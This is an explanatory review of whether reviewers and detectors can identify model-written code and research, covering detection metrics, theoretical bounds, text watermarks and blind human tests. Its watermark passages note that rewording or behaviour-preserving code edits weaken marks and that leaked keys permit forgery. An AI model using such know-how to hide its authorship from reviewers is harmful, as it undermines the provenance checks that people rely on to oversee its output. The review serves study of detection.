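# Can human reviewers tell when code or research was written by a model?

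## What is being asked and how answers are scored

Before a change enters a shared codebase, or a paper enters a conference's proceedings, reviewers read it and decide whether to accept it. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude now write a good deal of these submissions, usually under a person's name. Researchers have therefore asked whether a reviewer or a detection program can recognise model-written work, and how much it matters for supervising research if neither can.

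Version 6.15 of the Linux kernel contains a small patch under the name of the developer Sasha Levin. A patch, like a pull request, proposes a change to a shared codebase, which others review before a maintainer merges it. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports Levin's account, given at a conference in June 2025, that a language model wrote the whole patch, including the changelog that explains it, and that he reviewed and tested the result. The maintainer who had accepted the patch learned this from the article. In the reader discussion on the news site LWN, *Comments on "Supporting kernel development with large language models"* (2025), he wrote that the patch had looked like the output of some script and that he had thought of asking. He also overlooked that the patch removed `__read_mostly`, an annotation for data that the kernel reads often and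 rarely changes, because he believed that Levin had written the code and would not have removed the annotation lightly without mentioning it.

A paper submitted to STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, may contain a correct proof of an important result that its named author does not understand. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives this possibility as a reason for changing the conference's rules. The reviewer has the paper, the authors' names, any AI use the authors disclose, and a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should provide evidence of the authors' understanding. It is weaker evidence of who found the proof, since a person can study a model's proof until they can present it.

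In both settings, the person named is responsible for the work. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance now allows only humans to sign off a patch, and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing any AI-generated code in it. STOC requires every listed author to be human and to answer for the submission. Neither rule requires the person to have written the work. Open-source development grew on the stronger assumption that a patch has a human author who understands it, as *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) explains.

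### How the two kinds of review work

In code review, a contributor submits a proposed change with a note on its purpose. The reviewer sees a "diff", which lists the lines removed and added, often alongside automated test results. The reviewer can ask questions or request alterations, and then a maintainer, who has authority over the project's main copy, merges or rejects the change. A few altered lines may depend on thousands that the diff does not show, so reviewers rely on what they know about the contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects and found that, when the contributor did not own the code concerned, roughly 80% were merged without an explicit review.

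In peer review, authors send a paper to a journal or conference, which passes it to several researchers in the same field. These reviewers write reports and usually give scores, the authors reply, and an editor or committee decides whether to accept the paper. Many venues keep the process anonymous, including ACM FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows three weeks for reviewing, and reviewers seldom have the means to repeat an experiment in that time. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the machine-learning conference ICML involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026.

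### Authorship, soundness and intent

A reviewer may want to know who wrote a piece of work, whether it is sound, and whether any fault in it is deliberate. Suppose a loop in a program should stop at the last item of a list but runs one step too far, because the code has "<=" where "<" belongs. A test can show that the code is unsound. But the extra character is the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and whether it was a slip or an attacker's way of making the program read memory that it should not.

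Knowing who wrote something does not settle the other matters either. Levin knew that a model had written his patch, and he had written the kernel file it relied on, yet he also missed the lost annotation. The patch worked, its flaw was slight, and nobody in the discussion suggested that the flaw was deliberate. excors (2025), in *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, brought up the opposite case in the same discussion. A contributor known as Jia Tan supplied many useful patches while building up trust, then planted a subtle backdoor aimed at OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. Correctly judging that code to be human-written would not have protected a reviewer from the backdoor.

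One reader of Corbet's article argued that authorship doesn't matter if the reviewer can check the work itself, because a patch is either correct or not and review exists to find out which. excors replied that reviewers look for the mistakes that well-meaning people make, whereas a model may invent an entire programming interface and write tidy, well-documented code that calls it. The maintainer's account supports excors's view, since he said he would have looked harder and caught the flaw had he known a model wrote the patch. Levin's experience counts against that view. This is a single case, and the maintainer was speaking with hindsight, but it suggests that knowing who or what wrote a patch can help a reviewer decide where to look without ensuring that the reviewer finds anything.

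### From human-written to model-written

Authorship also comes in degrees. Work can be written by a person without a model; model-polished, where a person wrote the draft and a model corrected or smoothed the wording; mixed, where a person and a model each supplied some of the ideas, wording or code; or fully model-written. Researchers define these categories slightly differently. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes and counts a text as fully AI-generated when the model received only a topic or direction and decided both the organisation and the wording.

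A single scale of this kind does not separate who supplied a document's ideas, who chose its structure and who wrote its words. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes one writer who accepts a model's outline and writes every sentence, and another who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and rebuilds each paragraph. Venues differ over which of these contributions they regulate. The position-paper track of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS allowed AI in the research but required people to write the text, with AI only for copy-editing and similar changes (NeurIPS, 2026). *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) proposed classes for theory conferences based on intellectual contribution: no AI, AI whose help merits an acknowledgement, AI as coauthor and AI as main contributor. If a person wrote up a model's proof in their own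 words, the paper would satisfy the NeurIPS rule and still belong in Feige's last class.

Whether AI was used and whether AI did the work are separate questions that need different tests. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) states that a model helped to find and check facts for the essay and that a human wrote all of it. By that account, AI was used but did not do the work, and a detector that examines only the prose has no AI-written text to find. The two questions also need different answer keys, because flagging a paper that AI lightly polished is correct if the question is whether AI was used but a false accusation if the question is whether AI wrote the paper.

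Detectors differ in how they classify human writing that a model has polished. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested twelve detectors on 14,700 samples that models had polished to varying degrees, and found that they often flagged even minimally polished text as AI-generated. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports on a newer detector that does better by treating polished text as a separate class. In its tests, the detector classified 90% to 100% of model-written peer reviews as AI-generated, compared with at most 3% of human reviews that a model had polished, though neither paper's results show who came up with the ideas.

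Reviewers depend on what the author declares to learn about model-generated ideas and light model use generally. Projects have not agreed on what to ask. Hora and colleagues examined 281 open-source policies on AI contributions and found that 48.8% require disclosure, but the extent of AI use makes up only 13% of the details the policies ask for. A reviewer may therefore learn from a declaration whether a model was used, but not whether it wrote the work. The picoclaw project is more exact and has contributors mark each pull request as fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written, according to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026).

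Contributors rarely disclose AI use. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched public records for disclosures on pull requests from 2026. The median disclosure rate was 0.43% across eleven quantum-computing projects and 4.56% across eight other scientific projects that all ask for disclosure. These rates are a lower bound on actual use, and a missing disclosure is poor evidence that a person wrote the pull request.

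### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

In the simplest kind of test, a human or software judge looks at an item and says whether a model wrote it. The **hit rate** is the share of model-written items that the judge calls model-written. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of human-written items that the judge calls model-written. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge can raise the hit rate by calling more items model-written.

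Most software detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold, so the user sets the trade-off between hits and false alarms. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that GLTR, an early detector, flagged 99.3% of human-written texts at a threshold of 0.5 but 0.05% at a threshold of 0.95. Because the threshold can matter this much, researchers often fix the false-alarm rate first and then report the resulting hit rate. *AEyeDE* (2026) uses a false-alarm rate of 1%, arguing that wrongly accusing a writer is unacceptable in academic settings.

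False alarms are easier to measure than misses, since text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is almost certainly human. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on one set of academic texts from 2018 to 2022 and found false-alarm rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. Measuring misses requires items known to be model-written, and real submissions are not labeled that way. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could measure its detectors' false alarms on old essays but not their misses on new ones.

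**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a judge's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the judge scores a random model-written item higher than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three model-written items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two human-written items score 0.5 and 0.2, the model-written item scores higher in five of the six possible model-human pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. AUROC is useful for comparing judges, but it does not show how many hits remain when very few false alarms are allowed.

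### What a flag is worth

How likely a flag is to be right depends on the **base rate**, the share of items under review that are model-written. Suppose a detector with a 70% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate checks 10,000 items.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written items | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags (70% of those) | 1,400 | 70 |
| Human-written items | 8,000 | 9,900 |
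| False flags (5% of those) | 400 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 78% | 12% |

Both columns describe the same detector. When model-written items are rare, even a small false-alarm rate on the many human-written ones produces more wrong flags than right ones. In general, with base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). A more accurate detector has the same problem. Schnell gives an example with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, where flags are right about 16% of the time at a base rate of 1% and 95% of the time at a base rate of 50%. Unflagged items also need careful interpretation. In the 20% column, 600 model-written items go unflagged, about 7% of all unflagged items.

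Base rates probably differ substantially even within one conference. NeurIPS ran the commercial detector Pangram on 2026 submissions, and 28.2% of position papers received its top score, meaning every segment of the paper crossed the detector's threshold. In the evaluations and datasets track, 2.1% did. These figures only count flags, so the true base rates remain unknown, but reviewers in the two tracks should interpret a flag differently.

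Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not show most of this. At a base rate of 1%, the detector in the table classifies about 94.75% of items correctly, while a judge who answers "human" every time without opening any of them is correct on about 99%.

An experimenter can avoid that problem by using equal numbers of human-written and model-written items, but a judge who favours one answer can still distort the result. A reader who cannot tell the two apart and calls 80% of everything human-written will be right on 80% of the human-written items and 20% of the model-written ones. A study that used only model-written items would suggest that models fool this reader 80% of the time, and one that used only human-written items would make the reader look skilled. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy is 50%, which correctly shows that the reader cannot tell them apart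 but hides the preference for one answer. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 20%, so the reader flags human-written items as often as model-written ones.

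## How detectable model writing can be in theory

A judge who flags human-written and model-written items equally often cannot tell them apart. Even the best possible judge may do little better, because people and models sometimes write the same thing. The **total variation distance** (TV) measures this limit. It is the largest gap any judge could achieve between the hit rate (the share of model-written items flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of human-written items flagged). TV is 0 when the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 when they never coincide.

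Schnell treats human and machine writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts. Suppose a function can take only three forms, which people write with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and a model writes with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for each form, 50% + 15% + 5% = 70%, and the total variation distance (TV) is the remaining 30%. If there are equal numbers of human and model functions, a judge can do no better than to flag only the first form as the model's. This catches 80% of the model's functions but also flags 50% of the human ones, so the judge is wrong (1 − TV)/2 = 35% of the time. A cleverer algorithm would not help, because the function contains no more information about whether a person or a model wrote it.

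### The bound on AUROC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this limit into a ceiling on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the definition of TV. At any false-alarm rate, the hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV and can never exceed 1. Averaging this maximum hit rate over all false-alarm rates gives the right-hand side. If TV is 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. If TV is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, but a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would still catch at most 51% of model-written items. To catch 90% at that false-alarm rate, TV must be at least 0.89.

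Nobody can compute TV directly for real writing because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues expect it to shrink as models get better at imitating people, and they offer two experiments as evidence. In the first, which used an artificial language simple enough for exact calculation, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the second, they sorted the vocabulary of real text into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in web pages with those in the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The larger versions came closer to the web pages. These results are weak evidence about current models. Sorting words into five groups also discards most of what might distinguish two texts, so the true distances could be much larger.

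A working detector sets a minimum for TV. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, notes that a classifier with accuracy *a* on equal numbers of each kind of text implies a TV of at least 2*a* − 1. By the same reasoning, the hit and false-alarm rates in *SnapJudge* imply a TV of about 0.87 or more between model-written peer reviews and human reviews that a model had polished. The bound on detection is correct, but it does not show that detection is hopeless today.

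Garland mainly objects to treating human writing as a single distribution. Suppose 10% of writers have a style within a TV of 0.05 of the model's. A detector that catches 80% of model text must also flag at least 75% of what these people write, and therefore at least 7.5% of all human work. If instead no writer may face a false-alarm rate above 1%, and the writer closest to the model is at a TV of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of model text. Garland chose the numbers for illustration and had university essays in mind, but a reviewer of an anonymous paper is in much the same position as the university, because neither knows how the author normally writes. The problem would remain even if models stopped improving.

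### More text gives more evidence

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a small difference becomes detectable if the judge sees enough text. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a model's sentences and 45% of a person's, and their writing is otherwise identical. For one sentence, TV is 0.1 and the judge is wrong 45% of the time. A judge who counts the phrase over 100 independent sentences, and says "model" when more than half contain it, is wrong about 16% of the time. Over 400 sentences, the judge is wrong about 2% of the time.

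Their theorem gives the number of independent samples, *n*, that the best possible detector needs:

*n* = Ω((1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε)))

δ is the TV for a single sample, ε is the AUROC wanted, and Ω means that *n* grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it shows how *n* grows but doesn't give an exact count. Halving δ quadruples the text needed, because the requirement scales with 1/δ², which is 100 when δ is 0.1 and 10,000 when δ is 0.01.

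The samples in this theorem are sentences, so the implications depend on what the reviewer has in hand:

- **One function** offers very few samples. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, report that human solutions in three common sets of programming problems average 57 tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Unless the model's style is very distinctive, there is little for a detector to add up.
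- **One paper** may contain several hundred sentences, which could be enough at a δ of 0.1 but not at 0.01. Sentences on one topic also resemble each other, and a second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues shows that such dependence raises the number required.
- **One author's whole output** may run to thousands of sentences on many topics, and is the best case for detection. The calculation assumes that they all came from the same source, however. Strong evidence that someone generally uses a model would still leave open whether they used it for the patch under review.

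Mixed authorship makes detection harder. According to a theorem in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), if a share α of the model's text is human-like, the difference a detector can use falls from δ to (1 − α)δ. When half of a document reads as human, a detector needs about four times as much text to reach the same confidence.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested their claim. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two independent passages instead of one. That gain is suspiciously large, because a second passage would lift 73% to only about 81% if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. The researchers had also rebuilt the training data as pairs, which may account for some of the difference. More convincingly, the AUROC of several existing detectors rose from around 50% to 90% as passages grew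 longer.

The two theorems are compatible. TV in the first applies to the whole text under review, so a longer text can have a higher TV and therefore a higher ceiling on detection. Garland treats a submitted document as a single sample and concludes that the second theorem offers no useful guarantee when that document's TV is small. A reviewer who cannot get more text from the same source must rely on whatever difference the submission contains.

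### How a watermark works

A developer can also create a difference on purpose. Conferences that hide instructions in manuscripts to catch reviewers who use a model rely on the same idea. In a watermark, the developer puts the pattern in the model's choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published a scheme that much later work builds on. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a score and then drawing one at random, with higher scores more likely to win. The watermark intervenes just before the draw:

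1. The program turns the previous token into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token.
2. It uses the number to split the vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list.
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted scores, and the program starts again with a new split.

Anyone who knows the splitting rule can check a text without access to the model. They rebuild the green list at each position and count how many tokens, *G*, fall on it. Someone who wrote without knowing the rule should hit the list about as often as its size predicts. For *T* tokens and a green list that covers a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the z-score measures how far the count exceeds that expectation, in standard deviations:

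*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Suppose half of the vocabulary is on the green list, and 130 of a passage's 200 tokens are green. An unwatermarked passage would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so *z* is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Roughly one in 90,000 unwatermarked passages would score this high.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at *z* = 4, for a theoretical false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, and caught 98.4% of watermarked passages in a test on 200-token samples. At a base rate of 1%, more than 99% of flags would be correct, compared with 12% for the detector in the earlier table. But the false-alarm rate assumes that each token is independent. A person who repeats a phrase that happens to be on the green list will score too high, so the researchers recommend counting repeated phrases only once. Code is very repetitive, so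 this correction leaves even fewer tokens to count.

Longer text is easier to detect here too, because *z* grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If 65% of tokens are green, as in the worked example, a 57-token function scores about 2.3 and a 5,000-token paper about 21. Rewriting weakens the signal, because words that someone else chooses are green only by chance.

### Why code is harder to mark

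Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate a weakness of their watermark with a one-line loop that adds up the items in an array. After the first few characters, a programmer and a model would finish it the same way. Such text has low entropy, meaning that one next token is far more likely than the rest. A small bonus for green-list tokens will not change the model's choice there, so the text carries no sign of the watermark. A large bonus can force a wrong choice. In one program that Lee and colleagues examined, the correct word after "return" was "sum", but "sum" was on the red list and "mean" was on the green list, so the model wrote "mean" and the program failed.

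Their own scheme, SWEET, applies the green list only where the model's entropy is above a threshold, and the detector counts only those positions. They tested it with StarCoder, a 2023 code model, on three sets of Python problems that come with automated tests. For each scheme, they picked the settings with which the model solved the most problems while AUROC stayed at 0.9 or higher. The last column shows SWEET's hit rate at a false-alarm rate below 5%.

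| Problem set | Solved without a watermark | Solved with green lists everywhere | Solved with SWEET | SWEET's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% | 54.8% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% | 64.9% |

The model's successes on the three sets fell by 2.4%, 12.2% and 28.5% with SWEET, compared with 24.3%, 36.0% and 67.3% with the plain scheme. SWEET still loses more than a quarter of the working solutions on DS-1000 and misses about a third of the marked programs. Current models solve far more of these problems than StarCoder did, so the losses may differ for them. SWEET's detector also needs a language model to recalculate the entropy, and it works best with the original prompt, which a code reviewer seldom has. With generic prompts it did worse, though still better than the plain scheme.

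Newer schemes are mostly attempts to find better places for the signal. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) separates tokens that the syntax depends on from those that carry content. *PromptMark* (2026) found that SWEET significantly damaged working code. It instead prompts the model to use variable and function names that form a pattern, although strict versions produced names that looked forced. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) has a model rewrite finished code to add the mark, and again finds a trade-off between passing tests and detection. *SynMark* (2026) reports more correct code and a more robust signal on HumanEval than the schemes it was compared with. Robustness remains a problem, since *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) shows that edits with no effect on what a program does can greatly weaken SWEET. HumanEval consists of short, self-contained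 problems. A patch to an existing codebase may leave a model even less choice, because the surrounding code determines many of the names.

### What developers deploy

Google DeepMind had already watermarked some of the text from its Gemini models by 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted text watermarks in 2026 to comply with the EU AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. A secret key and the preceding few words replace the random numbers that normally settle the choice between plausible next words. The method does not add a fixed bonus to favoured words. Someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. A reader without the key should see no difference from ordinary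 output, so the watermark does not help an outside detector.

Code carries less of the watermark than prose because Anthropic does not apply it where a different token would break a program. That leaves comments and other arbitrary choices. Lee and colleagues tested another scheme that changes only the source of randomness, and its AUROC on the three Python sets was between 0.49 and 0.55, or about chance. That scheme differs in design from SynthID-Text and the programs were short, but the result suggests that a watermarked model could write a small patch without leaving a usable trace. The EU's code of practice on marking also excludes text under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University, and many single functions are shorter than that.

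OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and that watermarking would be optional for developers who use its models through the API (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". In the company's own tests, the detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, but 17% after a quarter of the words had changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). If 1% of the passages checked were watermarked, only about 45% of flags would be correct, even without any editing.

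A detected mark also does not show how much of the work was Claude's. Anthropic states that it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release which people drafted and Claude translated could carry the mark. So could a paper that a researcher wrote in Korean and had Claude translate into English. A paper that presents a model's proof in a person's own words would carry no mark. A missing mark also does not show that a person wrote the text, because another company's model would use a different key or none.

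Few reviewers can currently check text for a watermark. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service, but *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) found in November that most people still could not test for the mark. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first. Developers have a reason to guard the watermark keys, because anyone who learned the pattern could add it to text the model never wrote.

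## Blind tests with code

Reviewers with no watermark to check must judge authorship from the code itself. Researchers have tested how well people do this by showing them code whose origin only the researchers knew and asking whether a person or a model wrote it.

*Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2023 survey in which 21 developers judged whether Python functions were written by a person or a model, and 23 did the same for Java. All had three to five years of programming experience. Each saw 20 functions, ten from open-source projects on GitHub and ten that GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, had written from short descriptions of what they should do. The researchers deleted all comments in case they interfered with the developers' decisions. The Python group was right 50% of the time and the Java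 group 49.75%.

The developers correctly identified 41.14% of the ChatGPT functions (the hit rate) and wrongly attributed 41.59% of the human functions to ChatGPT (the false-alarm rate). These rates differ by less than half a percentage point, so their verdicts were almost useless for identifying who had written a function. The developers leaned towards answering "human" for both kinds of function.

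The 44 developers gave 880 answers in total, which is enough to rule out much skill at judging these functions. But there were only 40 functions, and a different set might have been easier to judge.

In *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024), Oedingen, Engelhardt and colleagues got a similar result with 20 people and 20 Python snippets, again using GPT-3.5. Half of the participants had a master's degree and 40% a doctorate, and they averaged five years of experience with Python. They did not know that half of the snippets were model-written. Their accuracy was 48.7% and their hit rate 48.0%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 51%. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points, somewhat more than the 11 points expected from guessing, so some participants may have used a cue that worked while others used one that misled them. The snippets contained usable evidence, since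 a simple program that added up token frequencies reached about 88% accuracy on the same kind of code.

In another survey, from March 2023, 27 developers with at least five years of experience judged both code and prose about code. They were right on 47.1% of the questions that contained only code. That figure is not quite comparable with the others, because the developers could answer "unclear", which was never correct. They did better on prose, reaching 77.9% accuracy on one type of question.

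### Instructors and familiar assignments

People who teach programming have done better than chance. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, Wang, Akins and colleagues (2023) gave ten instructors and teaching assistants 32 Java solutions to four assignments from introductory courses. Students had written 18 of them and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written 14. On average, the judges caught 69% of ChatGPT's solutions and wrongly flagged 22% of the students'. The researchers also report an overall accuracy of 69%, but the other two rates imply about 74%. Both figures are higher than the 56% a judge would get by answering "student" every time.

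The judges' accuracy varied greatly. At least one classified all 32 solutions correctly, and those with more experience tended to do better. But if ChatGPT had written one submission in five, only about 44% of the flags from an instructor with the judges' average rates would be correct.

Ellis, Casey and Hill (2024), in *ChatGPT and Python Programming Homework*, ran a smaller test in which the judges were two of the three researchers, both of whom had taught the course. They graded 36 submissions to three assignments, 27 by students from autumn 2022 and nine by ChatGPT, and rated how likely each was to be ChatGPT's. Counting "possibly" and "likely" as flags, the two judges together flagged ChatGPT's work in 12 of 18 ratings (67%) and students' work in 5 of 54 (9%).

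Half of those hits came from one assignment, which asked students to draw a stop sign like the one in a picture. ChatGPT received the text of the assignment but not the picture, and its signs came out wrong. The graders ran the code, saw the drawings and flagged all three ChatGPT submissions. On the other two assignments, they had 6 hits out of 12 and 3 false alarms out of 36. That is still better than guessing, but two people judging six ChatGPT submissions can't give a reliable estimate.

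The highest accuracy comes from a test in which judges looked at the code's output. *A comparison of human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 performance* (Yeadon, Peach and Testrow, 2024) used 50 submissions from physics students and 50 written at least partly by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each submission was a report with 14 plots. Three markers with doctorates in physics judged authorship correctly 85.3% of the time. The published percentages imply a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 13%. The markers noticed misaligned labels and odd font sizes in the models' plots and unconventional colours in the students', but a code reviewer may never see such plots. The markers also had 14 plots from the same source to judge together, and the calculations of Chakraborty and colleagues predict that a larger sample makes authorship easier to detect.

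Instructors had several advantages over the developers in the first three surveys. They knew the assignments and what the course had covered, and they could compare many answers to the same question. They also had to distinguish ChatGPT's work from that of students, many of them beginners. The developers saw unrelated functions, and in the survey by Xu and colleagues the human-written ones came from working open-source projects. A reviewer who knows a codebase well has some of the instructor's background knowledge, but usually sees only one attempt at each change, often from a competent programmer.

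### Two tests from 2026

In *The Perfection Paradox*, Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026) asked 16 specialists in API design to rate three API specifications for a children's social media platform. An API specification is a design document that lists the operations one program offers to others and the data each operation needs. Professional engineers had written two of the specifications, and a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on Google's design rules had written the third. After rating all three, the specialists had to say which was the AI's, and 3 of the 16 (19%) chose correctly.

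Three of the 16 experts answered correctly, which the paper calls significantly below chance. It reports a chi-square of 6.750, which measures how far the count departs from what guessing would produce. Each expert chose one specification out of three, so guessing would produce about 5.3 correct answers, and three correct answers give a chi-square of only 1.53. The published figure also doesn't match the 6.25 that results from wrongly assuming a one-half chance of being right.

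With the right baseline, 16 people guessing at random would do this badly or worse about 17% of the time, so the result is not evidence that the experts were systematically fooled. It is evidence against a strong ability to recognise the AI's specification, since a true success rate above about 46% would be hard to reconcile with 3 correct answers out of 16. However, all 16 answers concern a single AI-written document, which the experts rated higher than the human-written ones on most measures.

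The second test involved a system built to imitate students. *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is intended for education research and runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash by default. Language models usually solve beginners' exercises too smoothly, so the system hides some concepts from the model, withholds some error messages and makes one component carry out another's flawed plan. The test used an animated viewer that showed a program growing step by step. Since the model writes large pieces of code at once, the researchers split its changes into smaller steps that resembled typing.

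Seventy-one people, from beginners to professional programmers, each judged six real students and six simulated by a model. They were right in 450 of 852 cases, or 52.8%. They identified 43.4% of the simulated students as simulated (the hit rate) and mistook 37.8% of the real students for simulated ones (the false-alarm rate), so these judges also leaned towards answering "human". The paper itself defines a hit as a real student called real. Graduate students and professionals did no better than beginners.

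Wang, Cohn and colleagues conclude that their simulated students are perceptually indistinguishable from real ones. That conclusion depends on their threshold for equivalence. Their estimate of the judges' sensitivity corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54, and they count anything below about 0.58 as equivalent to guessing. Judges may have had a slight ability to tell the two apart, though too slight to be useful for a single decision. The system was also designed to look human, so the result is better evidence about deliberate disguise than about ordinary model output.

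The table compares the tests that allow both rates to be calculated.

| Test | Judges | What they judged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 44 developers | Single functions without comments | 41% | 42% |
| Oedingen and colleagues | 20 people, mostly with higher degrees | Short Python solutions | 48% | 51% |
| Wang, Akins and colleagues | 10 instructors and assistants | Java coursework | 69% | 22% |
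| Ellis and colleagues | 2 instructors | Python coursework, which they also ran | 67% | 9% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 3 physics markers | Sets of 14 plots | 83% | 13% |
| Wang, Cohn and colleagues | 71 people of mixed experience | Animated coding sessions | 43% | 38% |

### The cues people use

Thirty-one of the developers surveyed by Xu and colleagues explained their choices. They cited coding style 18 times, the code's logic 15 times and intuition 5 times. Several explanations sound reasonable, for example that ChatGPT gives variables longer names, follows naming conventions strictly and writes functions that do simpler things.

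The rule about names works for some pairs of functions. Xu and colleagues print two versions of a function that rotates a point. The human programmer called the new coordinate `newx`, and ChatGPT called it `rotated_x`. *Whodunit* (2024) gives a similar pair from a programming contest site. The human solution has shorter names, and the model's has blank lines and helper functions.

But the same rule fails on another pair of functions that Xu and colleagues print. Both look for a port number under three possible names. The human version checks the names one after another and stores the result in `qbitAdminPort`, while ChatGPT's version loops over a list and uses the variable names `envVar` and `port`. A developer who associates long variable names with ChatGPT would get both functions wrong. One who expects simpler logic from ChatGPT might too, because the human version is easier to follow.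 Even if models choose longer variable names on average, one function contains only a few, and its subject matter affects them as much as its author does.

The instructors in the test by Wang, Akins and colleagues looked for inconsistent spacing, spelling mistakes and input readers left open, which are common in students' work. ChatGPT's answers had a more professional style. This difference is smaller when the human author is a professional, so tidiness is then a weaker clue. Many software projects also run every change through a formatting tool that makes the spacing uniform.

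The API experts interpreted the same quality in opposite ways. Some who mistook the AI's specification for a person's said its "systematic consistency" showed experience. Those who identified it correctly found it "too elegant", without the compromises engineers usually make. Both readings were reasonable, since careful people and rule-trained models both produce consistent work. A reviewer would need to know how often each does so before treating consistency as evidence of who wrote the work.

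Mistakes are no more dependable as a sign of who wrote the code. Both graders in Ellis and colleagues' study flagged one student's drawing program as ChatGPT's. One wrote, "Everything about it just screams ChatGPT to me," and the other noticed a lot of technique alongside a thorough misunderstanding of the task. On the same assignment, both judged a ChatGPT submission to be a student's, though it was produced with the most carefully written prompt. One grader thought it looked like the work of a lost student who had copied classroom examples. A confused student and a model with incomplete information about the task can both write code that has correct syntax but does the wrong thing.

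Comments might help reviewers recognize a model's code, because they are prose and the March 2023 survey found prose easier to judge. Xu and colleagues removed the comments, which made their test harder than ordinary review. They also removed introductory sentences such as "Here's the implementation of the function", which a careless contributor might leave in. In the test by Wang, Cohn and colleagues, one participant was sure that the comments revealed which code came from the model, but the real and simulated students commented in similar ways.

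The cues that did work in that test mostly concerned the order of events. The simulated students wrote long explanatory comments during timed tasks, imported a math library before they needed it and switched mechanically between functions. Real students copied a line and then changed the names, or went back and caught a mistake. A finished pull request doesn't show most of this, although its commit history may preserve some.

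The instructors' most useful knowledge was of what the course had covered. Wang, Akins and colleagues single out solutions that use techniques students had not yet been taught. A maintainer might similarly notice a change that doesn't use a project's usual helper functions, but a new human contributor could easily leave them out too.

### What the tests leave out

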